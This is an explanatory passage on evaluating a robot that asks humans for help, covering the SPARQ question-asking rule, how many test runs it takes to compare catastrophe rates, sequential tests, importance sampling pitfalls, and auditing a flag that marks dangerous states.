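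The paper's main result is that SPARQ needed half as many questions as always asking. But random asking needed slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and earned a slightly higher return. The experiment therefore shows that help is useful and that constant help is unnecessary, but not that SPARQ picks better moments to ask than random asking does.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H acknowledge that random asking did well and attribute this to an intentionally simple task. The robot observes the cube's position on the table and chooses a position to reach for, so the right policy is roughly to copy its input, which it can learn from almost any answer. They argue that SPARQ asks at a steadier rate, learns faster than random asking, and should be more useful in harder tasks. However, they tested only one simulated task and had not yet checked the results across several random seeds.

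The rule would also need changes before anyone used it to prevent harm. It decides only when to ask, and the question is about whatever state the robot is in at the time. A delivery robot that breaks vases but delivers more parcels every day is improving, so it doesn't ask. Once the robot can't improve any further, the "no improvement" condition is always true, so it keeps asking. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H noticed these continued questions and suggest switching the rule off when success stays high.

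Testing with a program that answers instantly and correctly doesn't show what happens when a person takes 20 seconds to reply, resents the interruption, or gets the answer wrong. A robot whose learning has stalled may also be in a confusing situation, where a person's answer is least reliable.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one way of choosing questions leaves the robot with a catastrophe in 1% of its runs, and another leaves it with 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

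n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per method, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here that is 7.85 × 0.014875/0.000025, or about 4,700. Those runs would contain roughly 47 catastrophes with one method and 23 with the other.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that tests on real robots often have only 10 to 60 trials. That may be enough to detect large differences in ordinary success, but not to show that a selection rule halved a 1% catastrophe rate. With 60 runs of each policy at rates of 1% and 0.5%, there is a 41% chance that neither has a catastrophe and a 15% chance that the safer one has more. Larger reductions, or reductions in more common failures, take fewer runs to detect, but telling 1% from 0.1% still takes about 1,060 runs per method, and telling 10% from 5% takes about 430.

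Even 4,700 runs may not be enough if they all come from one trained robot per method, because training results depend partly on chance. Suppose the tester trains ten robots with each method and their true catastrophe rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With 470 runs per robot, the chance of detecting the difference between the methods falls from 80% to about 60%. More runs of the same robots would raise that chance only to a limit, because they wouldn't reduce the variation between robots.

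When a result is close, it is tempting to add a few trials and test again. In an ordinary fixed-size test, this raises the chance of a false positive above 5%. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), the tester starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of runs, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 based on earlier runs. If the new policy is no better, this factor averages at most 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every pair and stop when it reaches 20.

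On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Even if it reduced the trials by that much here, the tester would need about 1,400 runs per method. The method also distinguished policies faster when results included partial credit instead of only success or failure. For the vase, partial credit might depend on how much room the robot leaves as it passes. But a robot that always passes five centimeters away breaks nothing, so a better clearance score doesn't prove the robot is safer.

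### Testing the dangerous runs more often

Importance sampling can reduce the number of test runs far more. Suppose the robot passes the vase on 5% of its runs and catastrophes never happen on the others. The old policy breaks the vase on 20% of these passes and the new one on 10%, so their overall rates are 1% and 0.5%. If the tester starts every run just before the robot reaches the vase, about 200 runs per policy are enough to tell 20% from 10%. Multiplying the measured rates by 0.05 gives the overall rates.

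The saving disappears if catastrophes also happen elsewhere. Suppose the new policy, having learned to swerve, hits someone on 0.6% of its ordinary runs. Its overall catastrophe rate is then 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.6% = 1.07%, slightly worse than the old policy's. A tester who ran the policy only past the stand would wrongly conclude that it had halved the catastrophe rate.

Adding a few ordinary runs barely helps. If 2 of the 200 runs are ordinary, each has an importance weight of 0.95/0.01 = 95, and there is about a 99% chance that neither contains a catastrophe. In that case, the estimate will be near 0.5%, which is wrong, but its calculated standard error will be only about 0.1 points because the sample includes no catastrophes from ordinary runs.

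Weights can also become extreme when the tester changes the probabilities of events at every step. If a simulator makes gusts of wind twice as frequent as they really are, a run with gusts at 20 steps in a row has a weight of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A few calmer runs may then determine the estimate.

McEwen and colleagues add that the correction is often unavailable. Many methods take only the highest-scoring items, so the others have no chance of selection, and choosing items in batches makes each item's chance depend on the rest. They recommend setting aside a separate, representative sample for validation and counting it toward the budget.

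### Auditing the states the flag left out

The flag marked 1,000 of the 100,000 states in the log, and those 1,000 contain 200 dangerous errors. The flag needs a separate test to determine how many dangerous errors it missed among the other 99,000.

Suppose a reviewer checks 500 of those at random and finds no dangerous error, though perhaps two or three harmless ones. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n cases without an event:

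1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 500 states, this is about 0.6%. The unflagged group could therefore contain up to 0.006 × 99,000 = 594 dangerous errors. The flag would then have caught only 200 of 794 dangerous errors, about a quarter, even though the audit found none.

In medicine, the shortcut 3/n for this limit is called the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make side effects nobody saw in trials look more common than they are. The flag may well have missed nothing, but the audit is too small to show that.

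An audit would need about 1,500 random states, with no dangerous errors among them, to show that the flag caught at least half of the dangerous errors, and more than 12,000 to show that it caught 90%. If the audit of 500 finds one dangerous error, the best estimate is that the unflagged group contains 198 dangerous errors, which would mean the flag caught about half.

These limits assume that the reviewer notices every dangerous error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm when a study reports finding none. If the reviewer overlooks 30% of dangerous errors, the limit rises from 0.6% to 0.85%, or about 845 errors, and the flag may have caught less than a fifth of the dangerous errors.

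Lawyers face a similar problem when software selects documents for a court case and they have to check the rest. They call the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a two-point margin of error at 95% confidence. For the robot, two percentage points of the unflagged group is 1,980 states, almost ten times the number of errors in the flagged group. If the sample contained no dangerous errors, it would be much more informative, because the limit on missed dangerous errors would then be about 124. The supervisor should choose the sample size based on how many missed errors would matter.

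The reviewer also shouldn't know which states were flagged. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that if people can tell how someone previously classified a document, there is no limit to how wrong the resulting estimate could be. The simplest precaution is to mix flagged and unflagged states in one queue and hide the flag.

A supervisor who uses an audit sample to adjust the flag needs a new sample to check the result, because the old one tends to overstate the share of dangerous errors the flag catches. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove this for reviewers who keep searching until they have found a target share of a test sample. Suppose the robot's supervisor has ten dangerous errors, drawn at random from all those in the log, and lowers the flag's threshold until it catches nine of them. On average, the flag then catches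 9/11 of all dangerous errors, or 82%, rather than 90%.

### Signs of trouble

Comparisons and audits take time, but some failures show up earlier in the record of questions and answers.

**Near-identical states.** The robot takes ten steps to pass the stand, so its 100 most uncertain states could come from just ten passes of the same vase. The number of dangerous states per question would then be misleadingly high. To check for this, the supervisor can count the separate places in the list, or train a model on half of the answers and test it on the other half. If the model predicts those answers well, many of them were probably unnecessary. Smaller batches and a limit on the number of questions about each place reduce this repetition.

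If the selected states are past rescue, reviewers will often reply that no action would help. If the form doesn't allow that reply, their answers will vary between nearly identical states, and the robot will stay uncertain no matter how many answers it receives. The simulated rescues described earlier can help confirm that the states are past rescue.

**Fewer surprises may not mean less harm.** Suppose adaptive feedback selection finds fewer surprises near stands, while staff in the loading bay still report three damaged parcels a week. The questions about the loading bay may be missing the few states where the damage happens, as with the glass partition. Or the model may predict the damage correctly, but the penalty is too low to make the robot avoid it, and more questions won't fix that. The supervisor needs incident reports that don't depend on the robot's questions, sorted into the same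 groups.

**A flag may no longer fit the policy after an update.** For example, the robot might start taking the back stairs, which the flag has never covered. Dangerous errors can then move to unflagged states while the error rate in the flagged group falls from 20% to 2%, so the policy appears to have improved. A sudden change in the share of states flagged is one warning, and dangerous errors in a fresh audit are stronger evidence. McEwen and colleagues report a related problem with the answers: labels chosen to suit one model don't reliably help a different one. They recommend recording how each dataset was selected. For the robot, that means storing the policy and flag versions with every answer, and repeating the audit on new logs after each major update.
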